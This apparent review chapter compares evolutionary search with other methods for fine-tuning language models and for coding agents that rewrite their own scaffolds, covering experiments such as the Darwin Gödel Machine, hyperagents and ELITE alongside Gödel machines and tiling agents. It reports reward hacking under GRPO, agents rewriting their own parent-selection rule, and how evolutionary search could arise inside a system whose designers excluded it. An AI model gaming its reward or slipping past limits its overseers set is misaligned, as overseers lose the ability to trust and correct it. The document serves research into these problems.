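Across all seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy on Countdown puzzles by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, using the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used one setting throughout for evolution, so the tuning did not favour their method. But they tested only one kind of puzzle, and their largest model had 8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models.

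The methods differed in what they could find when applied to the smallest model. That model almost never solved a puzzle, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successful answers to reinforce. Changing the weights directly can create a copy that behaves in a way the original rarely does, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that this explains the gap. All three methods could alter every weight, so the improved weights were in the search space of each.

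It is not clear why 30 copies are enough when Zhang and colleagues needed thousands for a far smaller network. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions of change matter after a model's main training, but they did not test this.

Their claim that evolution is less prone to reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the designer wanted) has weaker support. They rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. It did not do this under evolution strategies, even without a penalty. This may be because evolution strategies optimise the average score of many networks with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights scores badly. The experiment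 covered only one task, with four runs per setting. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, reports that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary search has seen it exploit a badly chosen score.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models trained with evolution strategies lost a significant part of their earlier abilities as updates accumulated. The updates changed many more weights than GRPO's did and were orders of magnitude larger in total. Qiu and colleagues had found that models trained with evolution strategies stayed closer to the original than those trained with GRPO, but they measured this on held-out prompts from the conciseness task, which might not reveal losses elsewhere. A developer who uses evolution strategies should therefore retest abilities that the training did not target.

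*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution to train models so that their answers would agree with their own statements about what they know. The score depends on two outputs, and the paper argues that standard training cannot optimise their agreement directly because it corrects one output at a time. Evolution avoids this problem because it needs only a final score. The argument does not rule out reinforcement learning, whose reward can also depend on both outputs.

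### Why programs were hard to evolve

Evolutionary search has a clearer advantage over gradient descent when the candidates are discrete structures, such as programs. Gradient descent relies on small continuous changes, and a program cannot contain 0.3 of an IF statement. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* reports that evolutionary algorithms have rivalled human designers at tasks from controlling finless rockets to patching software bugs, but that their solutions tend to be limited in complexity.

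Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, found no case in which evolution had produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Patching an existing program does not count as starting from scratch.

One of Yampolskiy's examples, a 2017 system called AI Programmer, needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and that program still contained stray characters after the working code. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than six million generations. He also quoted an earlier review that found evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

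He considered several explanations, including a lack of computing power. He cited an estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputers managed about 10¹⁷. This comparison has limited use because a useful program may be far easier to find than an animal brain. His other explanation is more convincing. The space of working programs is enormous and discrete, and a small change to a program usually breaks it instead of making it slightly better or worse. Selection then has little partial progress to build on, as in the three-bit example.

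Yampolskiy argued that if evolution cannot produce complex software, it is unlikely to produce a highly sophisticated and dangerous AI agent. He made an exception for evolving the architectures and weights of neural networks, which he considered a strong possibility. His argument also weakens the case for banning evolutionary search, because the method has never written a substantial program from scratch and a ban would therefore prevent very little.

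### What can replace it?

Language models can now propose changes that often work, which those earlier searches could not do. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes an evolutionary search in which a language model performs mutation and crossover on code. In traditional genetic programming, people had to design the mutation operators for each problem, and general ones that worked well were hard to find. A language model has learned common patterns from large amounts of human code, so its proposals are better than random edits.

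This improvement comes from the variation step, which a program can use without a population. It can hill climb by prompting the language model for an edit, testing the result, and keeping the edit only if the score rises. Developers train language models mainly by gradient descent, so a system with no genetic algorithm anywhere in its history can still search the space of programs much more effectively than the searches Yampolskiy reviewed.

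Reinforcement learning can also choose discrete structures. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to write descriptions of other networks, layer by layer. A separate program built and trained each described network, and that network's accuracy served as the reward. The method adjusts only the probabilities of the first network's choices, so no gradient has to pass through the structure. The mathematics closely resembles that of evolution strategies, except that the randomness is in the first network's outputs instead of its weights.

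Differentiable architecture search goes further and turns the discrete choice into a smooth one. Wherever an engineer might use one of several operations, the network runs all of them and adds the results in adjustable proportions, such as 50%, 30% and 20%. Gradient descent adjusts these proportions along with the weights, and at the end the program keeps the operation with the largest share. Gradient descent can therefore choose the architecture, but only from operations that people have listed, much as people have to choose an encoding for a genetic algorithm.

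Misleading scores are harder to deal with. Restarting from random points helps when enough of those points lead to the best candidate, as in the three-bit example, and enumeration always works if the space is small. In larger spaces, some evolutionary methods keep a varied collection of candidates, including ones that score poorly now but might lead to better ones. A hill climber discards such candidates as soon as it finds something better. Other evolutionary methods reward novelty instead of progress towards a goal.

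Even this is not unique to evolution. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use the term open-ended search for any search that keeps producing new kinds of result, whether by evolution or gradient descent, and argue that the two versions "share the same abstract core". Any search program could also consult an archive. Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code have measured how much worse a search performs without an archive when a language model proposes the changes.

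## What happened when self-rewriting agents lost their archive of earlier versions?

Removing the archive from an agent that rewrites its own code is the closest thing to a direct test of the designer's hope. The agent can still edit everything it could before, so only the search changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, and some of the same researchers later repeated it on other tasks.

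The archive does not affect which changes are possible, because the agents are Python programs and Python can express any computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the archive and the agents' code as the changing state of one larger computation, which a fixed program could simulate if it had the same access to the language model and the tests. The experiments therefore measure how easily a search finds good changes.

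### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on programming tasks instead.

It starts with one simple agent, a Python scaffold around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration then proceeds as follows:

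1. The search program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own scaffold to carry out the proposal.
4. The search program tests this child on ten tasks, and on 50 more if it passes the first stage.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

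The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solved only a fifth of the tasks. The rule favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones, and only an agent with a perfect score has no chance of selection.

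Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, which contains real issues from open-source Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so part of the gain was specific to the tasks that guided the search.

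All of these gains came from the scaffold. The agents gave themselves tools to view a file by lines and to replace a single passage of text. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants eventually beat every earlier agent. A hill climber would have discarded both. The search therefore reached its best agent through lower-scoring ones, but it may not have needed them, since a hill climber might have found another route.

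### The scores without an archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of the system. Their appendix gives these best scores, in per cent:

| Version | Agent that supplies the code to edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any archived agent, by the weights above | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy | The best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed editor | Any archived agent, but the first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
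| No archive | The newest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. Its SWE-bench score rose three points, or about two more tasks out of sixty, and its Polyglot score did not rise.

Most of these results come from single runs. The appendix reports repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs and found one run for each of the full, fixed-editor and no-archive versions on each benchmark. The log of the Polyglot run without an archive covers only 20 attempts. Spending also differed, at about $22,000 for a full SWE-bench run and about $10,000 for a run without an archive.

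A larger problem is that the version without an archive loses both the population and the use of scores to choose what to edit next. If an edit makes the agent worse but leaves it working, the next edit builds on the worse agent. Few engineers who wanted to avoid evolutionary search would build a system that way, because they could save the better version.

The greedy version keeps only the best agent so far, which makes it a hill climber, like the self-improving coding agent in the next chapter. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks (19.7 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 16 of 24 on Polyglot). Keeping the best agent, with no population to breed from, therefore recovered most of what the no-archive version lost.

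The last third is harder to interpret. On Polyglot, the greedy version's 30.0% is far below the average of the full system's three runs. This suggests that the archive gives a real advantage, but nobody has reported how much greedy runs vary. On SWE-bench, the gap of about ten points comes from one run of each version.

### How selection makes progress from mediocre edits

He's reanalysis helps explain why selection by score mattered so much. On average, a working edit raised the SWE-bench score by 1.1 points in the full system and by 0.1 points in the version without an archive. A typical edit in the full system repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

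The edits also rarely repaired the failures that prompted them. Across 145 edits, the new agents solved 8.3% of the failed tasks that o1 had examined and 11.6% of their parents' other failed tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. An edit can still be useful without helping the examined task more than the others, for example if it removes a weakness behind many failures.

Selection can produce progress even when the average edit leaves the score unchanged. Suppose four edits in a row change the score by +6, −6, +6 and −6 points. A system that always builds on the newest agent ends with its original score, while one that rejects the two harmful edits ends 12 points higher.

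He simulated the three SWE-bench runs assuming the edits had no effect on average, using each run's measured spread of effects and proportion of working agents. The table compares the best simulated scores with the best real ones.

| Version | Median simulated best score | Range of 90% of simulations | Real best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
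| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

Selection among edits that bring no benefit on average is therefore enough to account for all three results. It may not be the true explanation, because He took the simulation's settings from the same runs it reproduces. The greedy version's 39.7% on SWE-bench also calls for caution, because the simulation shows that the full system could get a similar score by luck alone.

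Scores stayed flat without an archive, but they might not with a stronger model. By one calculation, an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would have been hard to reconcile with the flat scores in that run. About 26 of its 80 attempts produced a working agent. If a stronger model's edits gained one point each on average, that many edits would raise the score by about 26 points without any selection. The experiment used a model from 2024, and nobody has reported the same comparison with a current one.

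### The same test outside coding

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran each version of a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine five times. In the original system, o1 proposes improvements by following a fixed prompt written for coding. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the part that solves tasks and the part that makes edits, so it can rewrite the way it improves itself. The editing part starts with only an instruction to modify any part of the code.

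The agents worked on two kinds of task in the same run. In paper review, an agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward, and the final test required a new rule to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores after 100 iterations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

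| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Archive, fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The full system did significantly better than both reduced versions on both tasks. With five runs each, the difference is unlikely to be due to one unusual run, which was a serious possibility in the earlier experiment.

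The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning that format. An agent that accepted nearly every paper would be right about half the time, so most of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 may come from fixing the format rather than from better judgement. The starting agent in robot reward design had a similar handicap because many of its scoring rules did not compile.

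Without an archive, the median score over five runs was 0.0, so at least three runs scored 0.0. The upper end of the interval, 0.560, indicates that at least one run fixed the format problem and did about as well as guessing, or slightly better. The search could therefore find the fix without an archive, but not reliably. The experiment provides little evidence about which version would become the better reviewer if both began with answers in the right format.

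As in the first experiment, the version without an archive always builds on the newest agent. *Hyperagents* reports no greedy version, which would separate the loss of selection from the loss of the population. It does report a search that keeps an archive but picks parents at random, regardless of score. The average test score over both tasks rose from 0.030 to 0.428 with random parents and to 0.532 with the usual weights, so random choice achieved about four-fifths of the gain.

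The two experiments suggest that a search mainly needs a way to recover from a bad edit. Keeping only the best agent allows this, as does drawing at random from an archive, because the draw sometimes picks a version from before the damage. Always building on the newest agent does not. A designer who bans evolutionary search but lets the system restore a saved copy therefore keeps this protection. The inference is tentative because it combines single runs on coding with five-run medians on other tasks.

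Neither experiment shows how far such a search could go. The language models stayed frozen, the tasks were fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They also counted iterations and did not match the computation each version used. A much longer run might let the version without an archive catch up, or might leave it stuck where a version with an archive could still make progress.

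### Agents that write their own selection rule

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the archive or the rule for picking parents. People had written both, and the search program ran them outside the agents. The agents' ability to edit their own scaffold therefore did not depend on the evolutionary search. In the main hyperagent experiments, the agents could not edit the archive or the selection rule either, nor could they edit the language model, the task data or the tests. A later chapter examines this kind of limit.

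In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved the boundary and let agents rewrite the rule for picking parents. The rule began as a random choice. Within the first few iterations of all five runs, the agents replaced it with a version of a standard method that scores each possible parent as

normalised score + c × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

Here N is the total number of children so far, n is the number this parent has had, and c sets how much the search favours parents with few children. With 100 children in total, the square root is about 2.1 for an agent with no children and 0.7 for an agent with nine. Some runs also added code that raised c by 40% when it detected a lack of progress.

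The agents' own rules scored 0.491 on average, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule that people wrote. With five runs each, none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment shows that agents can write a plausible selection rule when allowed to, but not that their rule is better than a simple one.

Agents also recreated parts of evolutionary search without access to the selection rule. In one run, an agent wrote itself a memory file recording that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, while generation 64 was better balanced. In the file, it proposed combining the strengths of the two, a written form of recombination. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that an agent could run a whole evolutionary search inside a single step of self-modification, though they report no case of this. If they are right, evolutionary search could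 still occur in a system whose outer program excludes it, provided the agents can write code and have computation to spare.

### Judging parents by their descendants

Later systems kept the archive but changed how the search uses it. Researchers at KAUST, a Saudi university, introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025. It chooses parents by the pooled results of an agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade, because an agent's own score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform.

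Suppose agent A solved 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 60 of 90, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its descendants solved 25 of 90. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to select B if both had the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds each agent's results to its descendants' results, giving 63 successes in 100 for A and 30 in 100 for B, and would nearly always select A. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its combined success rate, then selects the agent with the highest number. Agents with few results have wider distributions, so they are still sometimes selected.

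The machine also has a rule for when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one. After N tests, it creates another agent only if the archive holds no more than N^α agents, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for example, then after 100 tests it creates another agent only if the archive holds ten or fewer. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's inventors proved that a search with exact knowledge of each clade's potential could, under certain assumptions, imitate Schmidhuber's original machine. A real search can only estimate that potential from the tests run so far.

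*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed the information a parent uses when it edits itself. In the earlier systems, each edit usually responds to the record of one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two other kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its own records on two different tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In the other, called cross-lineage hybridisation, it compares its record with that of an agent from another line of descent that attempted the same task. The agent then writes its own edit, rather than having the two programs spliced together as in a genetic algorithm's crossover.

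A mathematical model shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose a task requires five abilities and the agent lacks one. After a single failure, an editor that guesses at random which ability is missing has a one in five chance of being right. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those abilities, including the missing one, the chance rises to one in two, provided that both failures have the same cause.

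Liu and colleagues gave both machines the same starting agent, the same language model, and a budget of 200 tests and 24 new agents. For the last two rows of the table, they took agents developed on Polyglot and tested them on other benchmarks without further changes. Scores are percentages.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel-Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
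| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues say that cost limited the number of independent runs. The lead on Polyglot is much larger. The starting agent scored 68.3% on SWE-bench with a newer language model and no self-modification. That is higher than the score of the best agent the Darwin Gödel Machine produced in 80 iterations, although the two test sets were not identical. This suggests that a better frozen model can matter more than the method of search.

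Of the two new kinds of edit, only hybridisation requires a second line of descent. The other compares an agent's own records on two tasks, so a hill climber that keeps no other agent could use it unchanged. When Liu and colleagues removed this comparison, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%. When they removed hybridisation instead, it fell to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's result. The two reduced scores differ by about three tasks, too few to establish that evidence from other lineages helps more than evidence from the agent's own past.

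## Can a system rewrite its own code without evolutionary search?

A program can rewrite its own code without evolutionary search, but it still needs a way to choose which rewrites to keep. It can rely on a mathematical proof, test each new version against the last, have a language model review the code, or leave the decision to an engineer. How much the program changes depends heavily on which method it uses, even when the code it can edit is the same.

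### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may replace any part of its own software, including the part that decides on replacements. Named after the logician Kurt Gödel, it has no population and no random mutation. Nobody has built a full version. It would work as follows:

1. Its designers write axioms, statements that the machine takes as true. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, which inputs count as reward, what people know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. Another axiom defines utility, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
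2. The machine divides its time between two programs. One deals with the environment, for example by reinforcement learning. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that running it would be worthwhile.
3. The searcher can extend a proof only in a few fixed ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic, or recording what it has just read from memory. It therefore can't insert a false step if the axioms are true.
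4. When a proof establishes the target theorem, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The target theorem has the form

utility of switching now > utility of not switching and continuing to search

The searcher runs programs that generate proofs, rather than writing proofs at random, and gives shorter programs a larger share of time. Suppose the programming language has two instructions, so that each extra instruction halves a program's share. In phase i, the searcher runs every program whose share is at least 1/2ⁱ, for 2ⁱ times that share in steps. In phase 10, a one-instruction program gets 512 steps and a ten-instruction program gets one. A 20-instruction program that needs 1,000 steps doesn't get enough until phase 30, by which time the searcher may have used two billion steps. This is enumeration with a preference for short programs,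 and it soon becomes slow for the same reason as enumerating bit strings.

### What "globally optimal" means here

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal in the sense set by the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the expected reward from continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would bring 10 extra units of reward, while the axioms imply that further searching would bring 40 on average. The theorem is then false for that rewrite, and consistent axioms can't prove it, so the machine keeps searching. The Gödel machine compares a rewrite with everything it could expect to find later, while the hill climber stuck at 000 in the earlier three-bit example compares its string only with neighbouring ones.

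This claim is narrower than the phrase suggests. If the searcher would need a million years to find an excellent rewrite, that rewrite adds almost nothing to the value of waiting, so the machine may accept a mediocre one today. The guarantee also applies only to the world the axioms describe. If they describe the environment wrongly, a rewrite can be proven useful and still cause harm.

Optimality also makes the theorem harder to prove, because the proof has to account for all the machine's later searches. But the proof doesn't always need exact values. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes negligible time to install. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite is worth making without calculating how much reward the machine would get with or without it.

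### Why useful changes rarely have proofs

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would therefore have to ignore some improvements because it could not prove that they help. Schmidhuber accepts this limit but doubts that it matters much for a machine that will face only a limited number of events.

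The larger practical difficulty is the environment. Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's tool for viewing a file by lines helps an agent depends on how a network with billions of weights responds to it and on which bugs people report next month. Nobody has axioms that imply the answer. In Schmidhuber's easier cases, a few facts settle the question, as when an agent with an empty fridge must leave before the shops close at 8.30.

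The machine could still learn from experience. It can use axioms about probability and record observations as theorems, so it could run a test and reason from the result. But it would have to prove that the result makes switching now better than searching further, and the searcher would have to find that proof in time. The proof also requires assumptions about how future tasks will resemble the tested ones, which someone would have to supply as axioms.

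Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That seems wrong about engineering, where people adopt changes every day because they worked in a trial. The Darwin Gödel Machine also more than doubled its score through edits that nobody had proved useful. Requiring proof excludes many changes that people and programs can find by other means.

The Gödel machine is a problem for a designer who relies on excluding evolutionary search to limit self-modification, because it can rewrite all its software without such search. It can change its own utility function if it first proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. In Koch's scheme, this would be a change to the evaluation criterion. In practice, the machine would hardly ever change anything, because its standard of evidence is so strict.

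### Are tests good enough for changes to goals?

Yudkowsky defended a standard of evidence close to proof when he announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper on his research with Herreshoff. A tiling agent approves successors that are much like itself and have the same goals, and those successors approve similar ones in turn. Yudkowsky argued that statistical testing, such as an evolutionary algorithm's average score on a set of problems, is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe. His example was a change to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals.

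The argument rests on how small risks accumulate. If each change has an independent probability p of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, a thousand changes carry a total risk of about 0.1%, and a million changes carry a risk of 63%. The discussion under the post considered a billion changes. To keep the total risk at 1%, each change would need a p of about one in a hundred billion. Under ordinary assumptions, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/p independent tests without a failure, or 300 billion tests for every change. Even with that many tests, an average score would be a poor guide, because a disaster in one task out of a million barely affects the average.

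With proofs, risk does not accumulate with each change. If a system checks every change against the same axioms and the axioms are true, every conclusion is true. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, the risk is still 1% after a billion changes, leaving aside faults in the hardware or the proof checker. Yudkowsky did not claim that proof gives absolute safety, and he limited the proposal to certain kinds of change at certain stages of development.

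Commenters pointed out that some statistical methods also give extremely small failure bounds, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Others replied that this would take a huge number of trials, but a standard test for prime numbers needs only 167. Each trial makes a random choice and does a short calculation. If the number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible choices expose it, so the chance that it passes 167 independent trials is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This bound depends on a theorem about how often the test catches a fault. Nobody has a similar theorem for corrupted goals, which might affect behaviour only in a situation that no tester thought of. Yudkowsky similarly objected that a change of context breaks a guarantee if the test assumed that later cases would resemble earlier ones.

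Another commenter noted that the risks need not stay constant. If successive changes carry risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1%. But it is hard to explain why the risks would fall so quickly.

A machine-learning researcher in the same discussion proposed a method in which failures are not independent. Let X measure the system's quality from 0 to 1, where 0 is an unrecoverable catastrophe. Suppose no change lowers the expected value of X. If X is 0.9 now, its expected value at any later time is at least 0.9. Since X can't exceed 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that X is above zero. The system therefore has at least a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, even though each change is uncertain. The mathematics is sound, but as one participant said, the method mostly restates the problem. It doesn't provide a way to measure X or to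 find changes that satisfy the condition.

An agent that acts only on proofs must trust that whatever its successor proves is true if it is to approve the successor for acting only on proofs too. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this for some logical agents but left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, to which the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way.

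Yudkowsky's argument is an objection to evolutionary search only because such search relies on test scores. It applies equally to a hill-climbing algorithm, or to an engineer who approves a change because a benchmark score rose. A designer who bans evolutionary search but still judges changes by tests has not addressed the argument.

### Testing one version at a time

Most working systems use tests anyway. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its own scaffold around a frozen language model. In each round, a program tests the newest agent on a set of benchmarks, then selects the agent with the best combined score so far for success, cost and speed. That agent reads the records of earlier rounds, chooses an improvement, and writes the next version.

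The agent's success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The agent gave itself better tools for editing files and finding definitions in code. It gained little on mathematics and science questions, which the underlying model could already answer well without much help from the scaffold. The SWE-bench tasks also guided the search, so the 53% may overstate how well the agent would do on new ones.

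This system is a hill climber, because it always edits the best version it has stored and produces one child at a time. A failed version can still inform the next edit, but the stored versions don't serve as a population.

An earlier system does implicitly use a small population. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer*, began with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved other programs. Every call therefore compares several variants of one parent, although the first improver doesn't keep the lower-scoring variants or use them to generate new ones.

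The improvers got better over successive rounds when the frozen model was GPT-4, but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5. An improver developed on one problem also helped on others, though unevenly. The average score on a problem about dividing a network into two parts rose from 58.7% to 74.2%, while that on an assignment problem rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Some of the new improvers contained genetic algorithms, which GPT-4 included without being specifically asked to. These algorithms were presumably in its training data. Other improvers used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local peak, or beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once. Later versions of such a system can therefore contain a genetic algorithm even if the designer left it out of the first.

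Live-SWE-agent, which Xia, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes its scaffold during a task. It starts with little more than the ability to run commands. As it works, it is prompted to consider whether a new tool would help, and it can write one as a script, use it, and revise it. For example, if it keeps searching the same kind of file, it can write a search tool for that format.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the frozen model, Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.2% for the same model in the simple scaffold it started from. The gain is modest, about 16 tasks in 500, but it required no earlier rounds of search. The agent keeps one set of tools, not a population of variants, and judges them by whether they help with the current task. The next task begins with the original scaffold, so improvements don't build up unless someone saves the tools.

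### Judging an edit by reading it

Ren and colleagues removed test scores as well. Their coding agent, ELITE, rewrites its scaffold without anyone measuring whether the new version solves more tasks. Each generation has four steps:

1. The language model reads the agent's current code and a short history of earlier changes. It proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. The agent carries out each proposal separately, on seven copies of the same parent.
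3. Fixed scripts discard copies that don't run, lack a required part, or alter files outside the permitted area.
4. The model compares the remaining copies, picks out mechanisms that work together, and writes them afresh into a single descendant. If this descendant passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the parent. Otherwise the parent stays.

One generation shows why the fourth step can help. The parent's command tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out on very long output. One copy fixed the first fault and another fixed the second. Their descendant had both fixes and returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code. Keeping only the better copy would have lost one of the fixes.

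The table compares ten generations of ELITE with longer runs of the two archive-based machines from the previous chapter. All began with the same scaffold and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the frozen model. The archive-based machines used scores on the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, to guide their search. The other two benchmarks have 50 tasks each, and no system used them until its search had ended. The table also includes reduced versions of ELITE. Scores are percentages.

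| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, picks one of seven by test score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE, picks one of seven by model's judgement | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| ELITE, seven ideas written as one edit | 78.3 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
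| ELITE, one copy per generation | 81.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| ELITE, no validity checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE nearly matched the archive-based machines on SWE-bench Pro and outperformed them on the other benchmarks. It took 4.9 hours and about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it skipped the roughly 800 tests that each of the other searches needed.

The difference on the other benchmarks probably arose partly because the archive-based machines adapted to the tasks they kept testing. But ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro (25.6 points) than on Verified (9.3) or Polyglot (5.3), though it had received no scores from any of them. The starting scaffold may have had faults that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro. ELITE's lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is only about four tasks out of 50 on Verified and two on Polyglot. Three repeated runs gave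 similar results, but they used the same tasks, so they don't show how the systems would compare on a different set.

In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, only five of the ten generations produced a new agent. The score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% overall, but fell after two of the five replacements. Since ELITE doesn't measure scores, it couldn't detect these drops and return to an earlier agent. Without the validity checks, ELITE finished slightly below its starting score on SWE-bench Pro and far below it on the other benchmarks, so a model's judgement was not enough by itself.

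A stronger model and a better starting scaffold left less room for improvement. With Claude Opus 5.5 and mini-swe-agent, a widely used simple scaffold, one run raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7% to 83.3%. Ren and colleagues expect that once an agent has fixed the faults visible in its code, the remaining faults will depend more on how it behaves during tasks. Reading the code would then be less useful for finding them, but nobody has yet run ELITE long enough to test this.

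### Do seven copies make it evolution?

ELITE resembles evolutionary search in that it makes varied copies of a parent, discards those that fail the checks, and combines features from several survivors. Ren and colleagues call the process evolution.

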